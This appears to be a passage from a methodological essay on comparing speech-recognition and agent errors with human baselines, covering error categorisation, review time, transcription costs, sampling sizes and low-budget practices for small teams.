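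The error categories should come from human work as well as AI work. A list based only on agents' failures may leave out mistakes typical of people, such as overlooking a late change to the brief. Evaluators should also separate causes from consequences. If an architect misreads the scale of a sketch, every room will be the wrong size, but the architect has made only one mistake. Counting each room as a separate error could make the architect look worse than an agent that made five unrelated mistakes.

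Long projects also need longer reviews. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each comparison, and they spent 11.4 on average. That is enough time to notice an empty file or a video that lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but they could easily miss a wrong formula deep in a spreadsheet. A short review is likely to overstate the share of obvious failures. One remedy is to give specialists much more time with a random sample of the projects and use what they find to estimate how much the shorter reviews miss.

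### What a small team should keep

The full protocol takes a lot of work and money, even for transcription. Making a careful reference transcript by the Linguistic Data Consortium's method takes more than 30 hours of work per hour of audio. Three professional transcripts of that hour would cost $495 at $2.75 a minute, the price Faria and colleagues paid for their best human transcripts. An hour of speech has roughly 9,000 words, so if the three people and the recogniser each get 5% wrong, there are 1,800 errors to label. If two raters each label every error, at 20 seconds per error, the labelling would take 20 hours in total. The whole test comes to about 50 hours of work and $495 per hour of audio. Comparing invention rates of 1% and 0.5% needs 13 hours of audio, which would take about 650 hours of work and $6,400.

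Online recruitment can reduce such costs, but Ying and colleagues warn that it may bring in an unrepresentative group. It also works better for short questions than for professional transcription.

A small team can save the most work on the reference transcript. It can start with one careful transcript and have a checker listen again wherever any of the other transcripts disagrees with it. This will miss errors that everyone makes, but those should be rare when several people work independently.

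The team doesn't have to label every error. A random sample of 200 errors from people and 200 from the recogniser would give the share of each common kind to within about seven percentage points. But the team should examine all long insertions and long omissions, because they are rare and potentially serious. A second rater could label 50 errors to check that the categories are clear.

A few practices are worth keeping at any budget. Transcribers should write the reference from scratch rather than correct the recogniser's output. At least two people, and preferably three, should transcribe the same audio, even if that leaves money for only half an hour of it. The sample should include silence if real recordings do. Publishing separate counts of omissions, substitutions and insertions costs almost nothing because the scoring program already produces them. Sharing the transcripts also costs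 almost nothing when the recordings are public.

With half an hour of audio, the team could compare common errors but would learn little about rare ones. If it found no inventions in 180 segments, for example, it should report that and add that the true rate could be as high as 1.7%. A team that can't afford any human transcripts can still publish the recogniser's errors by kind. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who have no human baseline to explain why and to offer some other comparison, such as the results of a stronger system. The team should not call its recogniser "human-level" on that basis.
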